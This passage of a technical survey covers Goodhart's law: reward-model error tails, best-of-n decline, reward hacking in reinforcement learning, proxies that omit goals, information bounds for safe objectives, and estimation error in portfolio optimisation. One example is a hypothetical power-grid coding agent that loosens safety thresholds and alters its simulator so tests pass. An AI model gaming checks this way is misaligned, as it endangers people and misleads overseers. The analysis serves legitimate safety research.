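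Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. In their first case the goal $G$ and the discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. When the measure $M$ exceeds a high threshold $m$, the average goal is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the average goal is two-thirds of the threshold if the goal and the discrepancy are independent, 60% if $c=0.5$ and 100% if $c=-0.5$. Dependence changes how much of the measure reflects the goal, but the goal still rises with the measure, so optimisation remains benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees that the covariance between the goal and the measure, $a+c$, is positive. If it were negative, optimisation would do harm from the start, even with normal errors.

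Under joint normality, the average error can shift with the true value, but the spread of the errors must stay the same. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors are normal but their spread varies with the true value, the most extreme scores come from the options whose errors have the largest spread. If those are also the worst options, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random as n grows. This happened in some of their simulations, including one where the score still put about 83% of pairs in the right order. Arbital's example of the ten actions works in the same way, because the bad actions also had the least reliable estimates.

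Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for when such a decline begins. They consider questions with right and wrong answers, where the scores of each group are normally distributed. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

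$$n^\star=e^{\,d^2/(2s^2)}$$

where $d$ is how much higher right answers score on average, and $s$ is how much larger the standard deviation is for wrong answers. Suppose correct answers score 2 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the formula gives about 3,000 samples, and if it is 2, about 7. The approximation makes these numbers too low, but it correctly shows how sensitive the turning point is to a modest difference in spread.

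Unbiased errors do not make optimisation safe either. Kwa and colleagues consider a true value that follows a standard normal distribution and a score that is exact except when the true value lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to options in this middle range, so the expected true value levels off instead of rising without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better options in the range need smaller errors to reach a given high score.

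Heavy tails and dependence together can do much more harm. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large discrepancies occur mostly where the goal is small. Optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum of zero. They report, surprisingly, that the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. This is true at a given threshold, but fewer options pass that threshold when the tail is lighter. For equally strict selections, the tail makes almost no difference, and the top one in 10,000 options have an average goal of about 0.0001 in either case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which optimisation makes the goal worse without limit. The discrepancy in their case averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse.

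Their simulation of a recommendation system is less contrived. The simulated user's tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown, and the measure of satisfaction underestimates how fast they drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version with the highest true satisfaction.

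### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked normal or at least light-tailed, but the results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous.

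Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output. The chat model was so unlikely to write this sequence that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. The search found nothing like the theorem's large gains at small KL divergence. But it covered only a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a stronger method might find better ones.

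The measurements also cover only the scores, but the theorems about true value depend on the errors. Kwa and colleagues take light-tailed scores as strong evidence of light-tailed errors. That inference is weaker if outcomes can be catastrophically bad, because a score with a limited range can't fall far enough to reflect a catastrophe. The error in such a case is about as large as the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility but call their discussion of it speculative.

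Later work mostly agrees that the scores are light-tailed. Zhang and colleagues say that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, which is why they had to create heavy tails artificially. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave to a small language model's attempts at competition mathematics. The top 20% of scores fitted a normal curve closely, although the rest did not. This fit is only weak evidence about much rarer scores, such as the top millionth.

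Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied a classifier that gives text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Its scores on the output of four language models seemed very heavy-tailed, but the tails turned out to be light when Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one of the language models appeared to change the tail shape a great deal, but with 30,000 prompts the difference almost vanished. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable in this way. The meaning of "heavy tail" also varies between papers. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) rescale each prompt's scores to lie between 0 and 1 and use the term to mean that many responses score near the maximum.

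If scores and errors are both light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think it occurred because the errors were not independent, and outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also say that better searches might find heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones did not. In the comments on the forum version, a co-author wrote that without independence the result depends mostly on how good the outputs with extreme errors are, and did not expect them to be especially good. A reader concluded more strongly that without independence nobody can predict how optimisation will turn out.

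Gui and colleagues measured this directly, using public data in which 13 reward models had scored 32 answers per question on five kinds of task with known correct results. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were right at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. In one, accuracy peaked at two samples and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at 32. In three others, choosing the highest-scoring answer reduced accuracy from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of those three involved Starling-7B, which is from the same family as the reward model whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues.

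The spread of the highest scores, which developers can measure without knowing the right answers, predicted no better than chance where limiting the number of samples would help. The reward model's accuracy in ranking all the answers predicted this very well, almost as well as a statistic based only on the correctness of the top answers. These results support the view that dependence matters more than the shape of the score distribution.

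In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much broader conclusion from the theorems. They argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for heavily optimised general-purpose AI systems, and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The results of Gui and colleagues support the claim about the breaking point. Best-of-$n$ depends mainly on roughly the top $1/n$ of scores, so a test with 500 samples can't rule out a decline at 5,000. Gui and colleagues simulated one heavy-tailed error that caused no decline up to 512 samples, although they had proved that a decline must come eventually. The claim that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default has less support. The theorems show that it is possible under certain kinds of dependence, but they don't show that those kinds are common, and most of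 the 65 combinations showed no harm within 32 samples.

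## Theory: constraints, omitted goals and the information a safe objective needs

Optimisation can do harm even when the proxy contains no random error. A reader's comment on the blog post *Constructing Goodhart* gives a simple case. Someone wants to make $x+y$ as large as possible but can measure only $x$, and the available options are the points within a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 10 and is centred on the origin, and the starting point is $x=0$, $y=6$. At first $x$ can rise while $y$ stays at 6, and the total grows from 6 to 14 by the time $x$ reaches 8, at the edge of the circle. From there, $x$ can rise only if $y$ falls. At the highest possible $x$, which is 10, $y$ is 0 and the total has fallen to 10.

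### Policies as points in a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same thing can happen when an AI agent learns from a slightly wrong reward. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action according to a policy. For each policy, one can calculate how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The expected total reward is the sum of these weighted frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

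Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the frequencies. Any reward function is a direction in this space, and the total reward rises at a constant rate in that direction. The points fill a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape whose corners are policies that always take the same action in the same state.

With two states and two actions, the polytope is two-dimensional. Suppose the proxy increases fastest due east and the true reward increases fastest 40° south of east, each by 1 per step of length 1 in that direction. An optimiser that takes the steepest route up the proxy starts in the middle and heads east. Each step raises the true reward by cos 40°, or 0.77. Then the path meets an edge that runs 60° north of east. To keep raising the proxy, the optimiser follows this edge, which is 100° away from the direction of the true reward. Each further step raises the proxy by 0.50 and lowers the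 true reward by 0.17, until the path reaches a corner.

If the edge had run only 30° north of east, the new heading would have been 70° away from the true reward, so the true reward would have kept rising. In two dimensions, the true reward starts to fall when the path turns away from it and the turn plus the angle between the two rewards exceeds 90°. Each later edge makes a larger angle with the proxy, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly this kind of path.

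Simple portfolio problems have the same geometry. A portfolio's expected return is the sum of each holding multiplied by that asset's expected return, and a ban on borrowing or short selling gives the set of allowed portfolios flat sides. An investor who keeps moving money towards the assets with the highest estimated returns could therefore have the same problem.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common the effect is in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell. This happened less often when the proxy was close to the true reward. The effect therefore doesn't need a specially constructed example, but the percentage depends on their choice of environments and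 blends, so it doesn't show how often real reward models fail.

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, the optimiser should stop as soon as a step would raise the proxy by less than $\sin\theta$ times what a step of the same length straight along the proxy would add. For 40° this limit is 0.64. The optimiser therefore continues along the edge at 30°, which raises the proxy by 0.87 per step, and stops before the edge at 60°, which would raise it by only 0.50. Karwowski and colleagues prove that no true reward within the angle can fall before that point, and the rule prevented every decline in their experiments.

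The rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, though less when the angle was small. It loses reward because it has to allow for a true reward on either side of the proxy. If the true reward in the example had pointed 40° north of east, following the second edge would have raised it by 0.94 per step, but the rule would still have stopped the optimiser. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than the designer believed. Estimating the angle requires an independent way to judge the true reward, such as expert ratings.

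### Goals left out of the proxy

The polytope account allows the proxy to be wrong in any way. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that leave out some of the things people want. The model represents everything people want as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. A shared constraint, such as limited money or attention, means that beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

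Suppose a video platform has a budget of 2 units to divide between two attributes, revenue and community well-being. An amount $a$ of either is worth $1-e^{-a}$, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and the harm grows quickly as an amount falls below zero. The proxy counts only revenue.

| Revenue | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
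| 4 | −2 | −5.4 |
| 6 | −4 | −52.6 |

Optimising revenue helps at first, because the platform had neglected it, but by the third row the gain has disappeared. If well-being can't fall below zero, the optimiser has to stop there; otherwise it keeps reducing well-being for extra revenue that is worth almost nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at some point, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. As the third row shows, that need not be a disaster. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which any proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes the result arbitrarily bad. First, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns and rising costs both tend to satisfy the first condition. Without either, if a unit of revenue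 were always worth twice as much as a unit of well-being and cost the same, trading well-being for revenue would always help.

*Constructing Goodhart* explains why such trade-offs are common in practice, using the story of a Soviet nail factory whose managers are judged by the number of nails, so they make huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If the factory had started with a randomly chosen mould, its nails would have been as likely to be too big as too small, and aiming for more nails might also have improved their size. But most real factories have already made the changes that improve one thing without worsening another, so making more nails means making them smaller or weaker. Even this can help for a while if perfectionism had led the factory to make too few.

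Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to avoid the harm. The first is to make the optimiser leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. However, it is hard to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. The second is for people to update the proxy as the world changes, always rewarding whatever they currently care about most. In the example, they would reward revenue until both attributes reached 1 unit, then stop.

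Updating guarantees improvement only if the world changes slowly compared with how often people step in and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. A wasteful optimiser might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. If people can't rule that out, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the optimiser off immediately.

### Proxies that never rank policies backwards

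A designer might hope that a proxy, even if imperfect, never rewards a change for the worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as *hackable* if it ranks some policy above another when the true reward ranks them the other way round. A proxy can still be unhackable if it ranks two policies equally when the true reward does not.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, while one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

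The first proxy is unhackable only because the robot must either clean a room every day or never clean it. Suppose it can also clean a room on only some days. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction. Over such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies equally or rank them exactly as the true reward does. The drawing of the polytope shows why. If the proxy and the true reward point 1° apart, there is a 1° wedge of directions in which the proxy rises and the true reward falls, and it disappears only when the two directions coincide. Considering only policies that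 score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because that smaller set also leaves room for small changes.

Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still distinguishes some policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their theorem, that the policies must not all lie on one line in the plot. If they do, any reward that distinguishes them must rank them in one order or its reverse.

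The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that have the right goal but a wrong model of how the world responds to their actions. Over broad sets of policies, a model that doesn't rank all policies correctly must either rank some pair backwards or rank all policies equally. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee an exception here. Someone who only wants more money but has an imperfect model of the market is closer to this case than to the robot's.

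In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call unhackability a "clearly too restrictive" standard for a reasonable proxy. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. For example, a proxy for dishwashing is hackable if it gives a low score to a policy that would solve climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover that policy.

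They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports only the first claim. It rules out a guarantee that covers every pair of policies, but training may never enter the harmful wedge if it is narrow.

However, a small error in the reward can cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal worth a large reward $M$, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives $M/20$ for each step in an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching the goal. The agent maximises its average proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state forever, so it never reaches the goal.

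### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must communicate about their preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximise the resulting objective. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy rewards it for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the code still passes. The designer could penalise either trick after identifying it, but there may be far too many possible tricks to list in advance.

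The theory uses two baselines. *Contemporary value* is the best expected result of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. *Primordial value* is the best expected result of an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a goal chosen without such information. Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be much lower, because a highly capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines.

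Their main theorem says that avoiding catastrophe requires

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma\right)$$

The left-hand side is the information, in bits, that the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $\bar V$ is the primordial value and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent pursues that arbitrary goal. The KL divergence is between two biased coins that land heads with the two probabilities shown. For each outcome, a capable agent aiming for it has some chance of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest of these chances is $p$.

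A simplified version shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being safe, and the outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which the agent will be able to reach. The designer has to write the objective before knowing which group that is, and the agent will then choose the highest-scoring outcome in it. For the choice to be safe half the time, the objective needs about 9 bits of information per group, which is the KL factor. The groups share no outcomes, so the total is about 9,000 bits. The factor $1/p$, here 1,000, is roughly the number of groups the objective has to cover.

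Marklund and colleagues suggest that for the coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might need millions or billions of backups. These figures are illustrative, and the bound depends heavily on them. With a one-in-a-million chance of safety and a billion groups, the bound is about 9 billion bits, or about a gigabyte. The labels on the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released contain at most one bit each, far too little to meet this bound. But reward models usually start from language models trained on much more than a gigabyte of human writing, which also contains information about what people want.

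The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. Real preferences aren't independent in this way, since two futures that differ by one character in a log file are about equally good. Reward models work only because judgements about some answers carry over to similar ones. If the designer's preferences followed one of a million possible rules, 20 bits would be enough to identify it, however many outcomes there were.

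Marklund and colleagues offer a partial answer by sorting similar outcomes into clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, which is independent of the rewards of other clusters. The same bound then holds, except that $p$ is now the highest chance of reaching any one cluster. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, the agent can reach either every outcome in a cluster or none, so $p$ is the same as before.

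At the opposite extreme, suppose a cluster contains a billion outcomes and the agent has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being able to reach each of them. It then has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one, and the factor $1/p$ falls from a billion to 1.6 or less. Since $p$ is the highest chance for any cluster, a single cluster that is easy to reach is enough to make the bound weak. The set of all futures in which the power grid keeps working might be one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are unlikely to fit their cluster model exactly, and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. Until someone extends the theorem to preferences with realistic patterns, it gives little idea of how much information a safe objective would need in practice.

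Their companion result is more encouraging. The agent starts from the policies that achieve the contemporary value and moves towards higher proxy scores under a KL penalty. If some of these starting policies are really better than others, then for any information limit above zero, optimising some proxy within the limit at some level of pressure beats the contemporary value. In the coding example, that means beating the grid's performance under its current human managers.

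The proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. Under very light optimisation pressure, the noise has no effect on average, while the small true component moves the agent towards better policies. Similarly, in the polytope account, the true reward initially rises whenever the angle is below 90°. The theorem doesn't specify how much pressure is safe or how large the gain will be. It also requires the proxy's errors to be unrelated to the true reward, and we can't assume this of real reward models.

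### A scale for catastrophe

A follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), replaces both baselines. It calls the earlier paper's idea of an agent with an unrelated goal "problematic", because it depends on what such an agent would likely achieve in a particular environment, which isn't obvious.

The new upper baseline, *baseline value*, is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one, *orthogonal value*, is the value of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, these events are drawn from the simplest possible probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. In the building game Minecraft, a very simple distribution might fill the world with random blocks or with nothing but air. Either would be a disaster for a player who had spent years building a city, but the player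 would still prefer it to the city they would hate most.

Marklund and colleagues chose this lower baseline over the worst possible result because they are concerned with agents that cause harm as a by-product, and only a malicious agent would aim for the worst. By contrast, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines catastrophe as the worst possible performance. It examines when an agent with catastrophic values could pass an imperfect test of its alignment.

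The two new baselines provide a scale. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

$$V\;\le\;\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

where $V^{\perp}$ is the orthogonal value and $V^{\emptyset}$ the baseline value. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves around a grid with good and bad regions, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that scores 3.9 has destroyed half the difference, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic. A household robot that knocks over a vase also does harm, but it would barely register on such a scale. Hackability makes no such distinction, since it depends only on whether the proxy ranks two policies backwards and ignores how much worse one of them is.

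The new definitions make little difference to the information bound. The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes. Under that assumption, any outcome chosen without regard to the true reward has the same expected value, so the old and new lower baselines are equal. The objection that real preferences have patterns applies equally under the old and new definitions.

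## Simulations: optimised portfolios built on estimated returns and risks

A mean-variance investor wants a high expected return and a low variance. Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, write this aim as maximising

$$U(w)=w^{\top}\mu-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,w^{\top}\Sigma\,w$$

Here $w$ lists the share of wealth in each risky asset, and any remaining money earns the risk-free rate. The list $\mu$ gives each asset's expected return above that rate, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, and $\gamma$ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. $U$ is the certain gain over the risk-free rate that the investor would value as highly as the portfolio. If the investor can borrow freely and sell assets short (bet on their price falling), the best portfolio is

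$$w^{*}=\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

With one risky asset, the optimal share is its expected return above the risk-free rate divided by $\gamma$ times its variance. An investor with $\gamma=3$ should put half their money in an asset with an expected return 6 percentage points above the risk-free rate and a volatility (standard deviation of returns) of 20%. With several assets, the inverse matrix also accounts for how well they hedge one another. Nobody knows $\mu$ or $\Sigma$, so the simplest approach, the plug-in method, replaces them with the averages and covariances of past returns.

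### Error maximisation

The inverse covariance matrix magnifies estimation errors when two assets are nearly alike. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example of two assets that each have an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half in each. If the investor estimates 9% for the first asset and gets everything else right, the formula puts 635% of the money in the first asset and −535% in the second. The portfolio's forecast return is 14.4%. Its true expected return is still 8%, as it is for any mix of the two assets, but its volatility rises to 26%. A one-point error is ordinary, because even with ten years of data the estimated difference between the two assets' returns has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

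In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) called this tendency to maximise the effects of input errors the method's major problem. He warned that without constraints, an optimised portfolio can do worse than one that divides the money equally. But he still preferred optimisation to many ad hoc methods, because it uses information efficiently and can accommodate a client's constraints.

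Mark Kritzman, another investment researcher, replied in 2006 that critics exaggerated the problem. If two assets behave alike, an estimation error may shift a lot of money from one to the other, but it hardly changes the portfolio's return. If they behave very differently, a small error shifts little money. But *Error Maximization*, a chapter of a book Kritzman co-wrote, does say that optimisation favours assets with overestimated returns and underestimated risks, and that adding more asset classes usually makes this worse.

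The two-asset example shows when Kritzman is right. If the investor can't sell short, the optimiser puts everything in the first asset, and the error does no harm because that asset has the same true return as the best portfolio and practically the same volatility. The error becomes harmful when short selling allows a huge bet on the difference between the assets.

In a comment on Kritzman's article, Michaud (2019) tested the argument on Kritzman's examples. One was a choice among eight countries' stock indexes with nearly equal expected returns. Michaud treated Kritzman's inputs as the truth, simulated 60 months of returns from them, optimised on the simulated data and scored the resulting portfolio with the true inputs. At the middle of three levels of risk aversion, the best possible portfolio had a utility of 3.3 and an equally weighted one had 3.0, but the optimised portfolios averaged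 1.3. Their average Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility) was 0.30, against 0.35 for equal weighting. In Kritzman's other example, with four very different indexes, optimisation did about as well as equal weighting.

Michaud runs New Frontier Advisors, which sells an alternative optimiser. The comment refers readers to that method, but the simulation is simple enough for others to check. A better objection is that equal weighting is almost optimal when expected returns are almost equal, so this example was a very hard test for any optimiser. But the fall from 3.3 to 1.3 doesn't depend on the comparison with equal weighting. It suggests that errors can be harmful even among fairly similar assets, although eight national stock markets are much less alike than two assets with a correlation of 0.99.

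### Three frontiers

The *efficient frontier* is a graph of the portfolios with the highest expected return at each level of risk. Broadie's *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters* distinguishes three versions of it. The *true* frontier uses the true parameters. The *estimated* frontier uses estimates and is the only one an investor can see. The *actual* frontier shows the true expected return and risk of the portfolios on the estimated frontier.

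Broadie simulated 24 months of returns for five securities with true expected returns of between 0.6% and 2.2% a month, and did not allow short selling. The third security had a true expected return of 1.4% but happened to average 4.2% in the simulated data, so the portfolio with the highest estimated return consisted entirely of this security. Its true return of 1.4% was the lowest of any portfolio on the actual frontier. The portfolio with the lowest estimated risk was close to the one with the lowest true risk. Broadie repeated the simulation and found that this result was fairly typical.

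The two ends differ because average returns are much harder to estimate than volatilities. Suppose one security earns an average of 1.5% a month and another 1.0%, each has a volatility of 7%, and their correlation is 0.5. An investor needs almost 27 years of monthly returns to have a 90% chance of identifying the better one. If the securities instead have the same expected return but volatilities of 7% and 6%, the investor needs less than five years of returns to identify the safer one with the same confidence.

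Using more history creates another problem, because markets change. Broadie tested returns on five US asset classes from 1926 to 1988 and found strong evidence of changing parameters in samples longer than 30 years. In the simulations, one fairly modest accuracy target required about 30 years of data even with constant parameters. A method that halved the errors in expected returns would reduce this to about eight years. Halving the errors in volatilities and correlations made almost no difference, except for investors who cared mostly about low risk.

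The forecasts become more inflated as the number of securities grows, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Broadie used 48 months of data and assumed the investor had halved the errors in the expected returns. With five securities, the forecast return was still too high by an average of 4.7 percentage points a year. With 40 securities it was too high by 10.6 points, although no security had a true expected return above 26.4%.

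### From disappointment to harm

An inflated forecast doesn't show that the investor should have optimised less. Kan and Zhou's results can help settle whether the investor should have, because they give the average true value of $U$ for a plug-in portfolio when returns are normal and independent over time.

Suppose first that the investor knows the covariance matrix and estimates only the expected returns, from $T$ months of data on $N$ assets. If the best possible portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio of $\theta$, its value is $\theta^2/2\gamma$. Estimation error reduces this value by $N/(2\gamma T)$ on average, so the investor would do better to leave all the money at the risk-free rate if $\theta^2$ is less than $N/T$. With ten assets and ten years of data, the plug-in portfolio is worth holding only if the best portfolio has an annual Sharpe ratio above 1.0, which is very high.

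Estimating the covariance matrix as well inflates the average position by a factor of $T/(T-N-2)$ and magnifies the errors in the expected returns. The table follows from Kan and Zhou's results for ten assets, 120 months of data, $\gamma=3$ and a best portfolio with an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.7. The investor starts with all their money in the risk-free asset and moves step by step towards the positions given by the formula.

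| Share of recommended positions taken | Forecast value of $U$ per month | True value of $U$ per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 1.0% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 0.04% |
| 75% | 2.1% | −0.46% |
| 100% | 2.3% | −1.32% |

This is overoptimisation in the strict sense. The forecast rises all the way to the recommended positions, while the true value peaks at about a quarter of their size and turns negative well before they are reached. An investor who knew the true parameters would get 0.67% a month. The expected gain grows in proportion to the positions, but the penalty for risk grows with their square, and noise in the estimates makes the recommended positions far too large. In this example, noise accounts for about two-thirds of the portfolio's apparent squared Sharpe ratio.

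### The comparison with equal weighting

Dividing money equally among $N$ assets requires no estimates, so it is a natural benchmark for optimisation. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal weighting with 14 optimising models on seven datasets of monthly returns, including US industries and international stock indexes. Many of the models corrected for estimation error. None consistently beat equal weighting on Sharpe ratio, value to a mean-variance investor or the amount of trading required.

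The model with the best Sharpe ratios in the 2006 draft minimised variance under a ban on short selling and did not use expected returns. Its advantage over equal weighting was not statistically significant in any of the seven datasets. DeMiguel and colleagues also derived that, with parameters typical of the US stock market, the plug-in method would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years. In simulations, the models with corrections for estimation error also needed very long histories.

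These lengths depend on how good equal weighting already is. Optimisation is more likely to beat it when there are few assets, the history is long and the best portfolio is truly much better than the equal one. DeMiguel and colleagues present equal weighting as a benchmark, not a recommended strategy. Their main finding is also weaker than saying that equal weighting wins. Sharpe ratios measured over a few decades are noisy, so they could have missed a modest but real advantage for one of the models.

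By contrast, Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) report in *In Defense of Optimization* that optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones, even with naive inputs. They attribute the earlier result to estimating expected returns from short, recent samples, which often gives implausible values. But Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found some support for the earlier result.

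The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. DeMiguel and colleagues also found that errors in expected returns do much more damage than errors in covariances. Kritzman and colleagues object to blaming the optimiser for bad inputs. Their objection is reasonable, but an investor who has only bad inputs will still get a bad portfolio from the optimiser, and a worse one than from a method that ignores those inputs.

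### Why optimised portfolios are riskier than forecast

An investor who minimises risk without forecasting returns works with more reliable estimates, but the optimiser still favours assets that look safer than they are. *Second Order Risk* (Shepard, 2009) gives an example with two assets that both have a true volatility of 10%. A manager observes ten returns on each and buys the one with the lower measured volatility. The manager's volatility forecast then averages only 8.7%. Shepard, a researcher at the risk-model company MSCI Barra, concludes that managing a portfolio with a risk model can tilt it towards the model's weaknesses.

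With many assets, the optimiser can also exploit accidental correlations. Two assets that happened to move in opposite directions in the sample look like a good hedge, even if they are unrelated. Basak, Jagannathan and Ma (2004), in *A Jackknife Estimator for Tracking Error Variance of Optimal Portfolios*, work out the effect for a portfolio that minimises variance without limits on its positions. They assume that returns are normal and independent over time. If the truly safest portfolio has a variance of $\sigma_*^2$, the average forecast and the average true variance of the chosen portfolio are

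$$\text{forecast}=\frac{T-N}{T-1}\,\sigma_*^2,\qquad \text{true}=\frac{T-2}{T-N-1}\,\sigma_*^2$$

The forecast is too low because the optimiser has fitted the positions to accidents of the sample. The true variance is above the minimum because those positions are not the best ones for the future. Dividing the second expression by the first and taking the square root gives

$$\frac{\text{true volatility}}{\text{forecast volatility}}\approx\frac{1}{1-N/T}$$

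With 100 assets and 200 periods, the ratio of true to forecast volatility is about two. If the safest possible portfolio has a volatility of 10%, the optimised portfolio has a forecast volatility of 7.1% and a true volatility of 14.1%. Shepard derives the same factor for portfolios that also take account of expected returns, and finds it in a simulation with 50 assets and 100 periods.

These formulas also show when a larger choice of assets does harm. Suppose the assets are uncorrelated, each has a volatility of 20%, and the investor has 200 periods of data:

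| Number of assets | Forecast volatility | True volatility | Volatility with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
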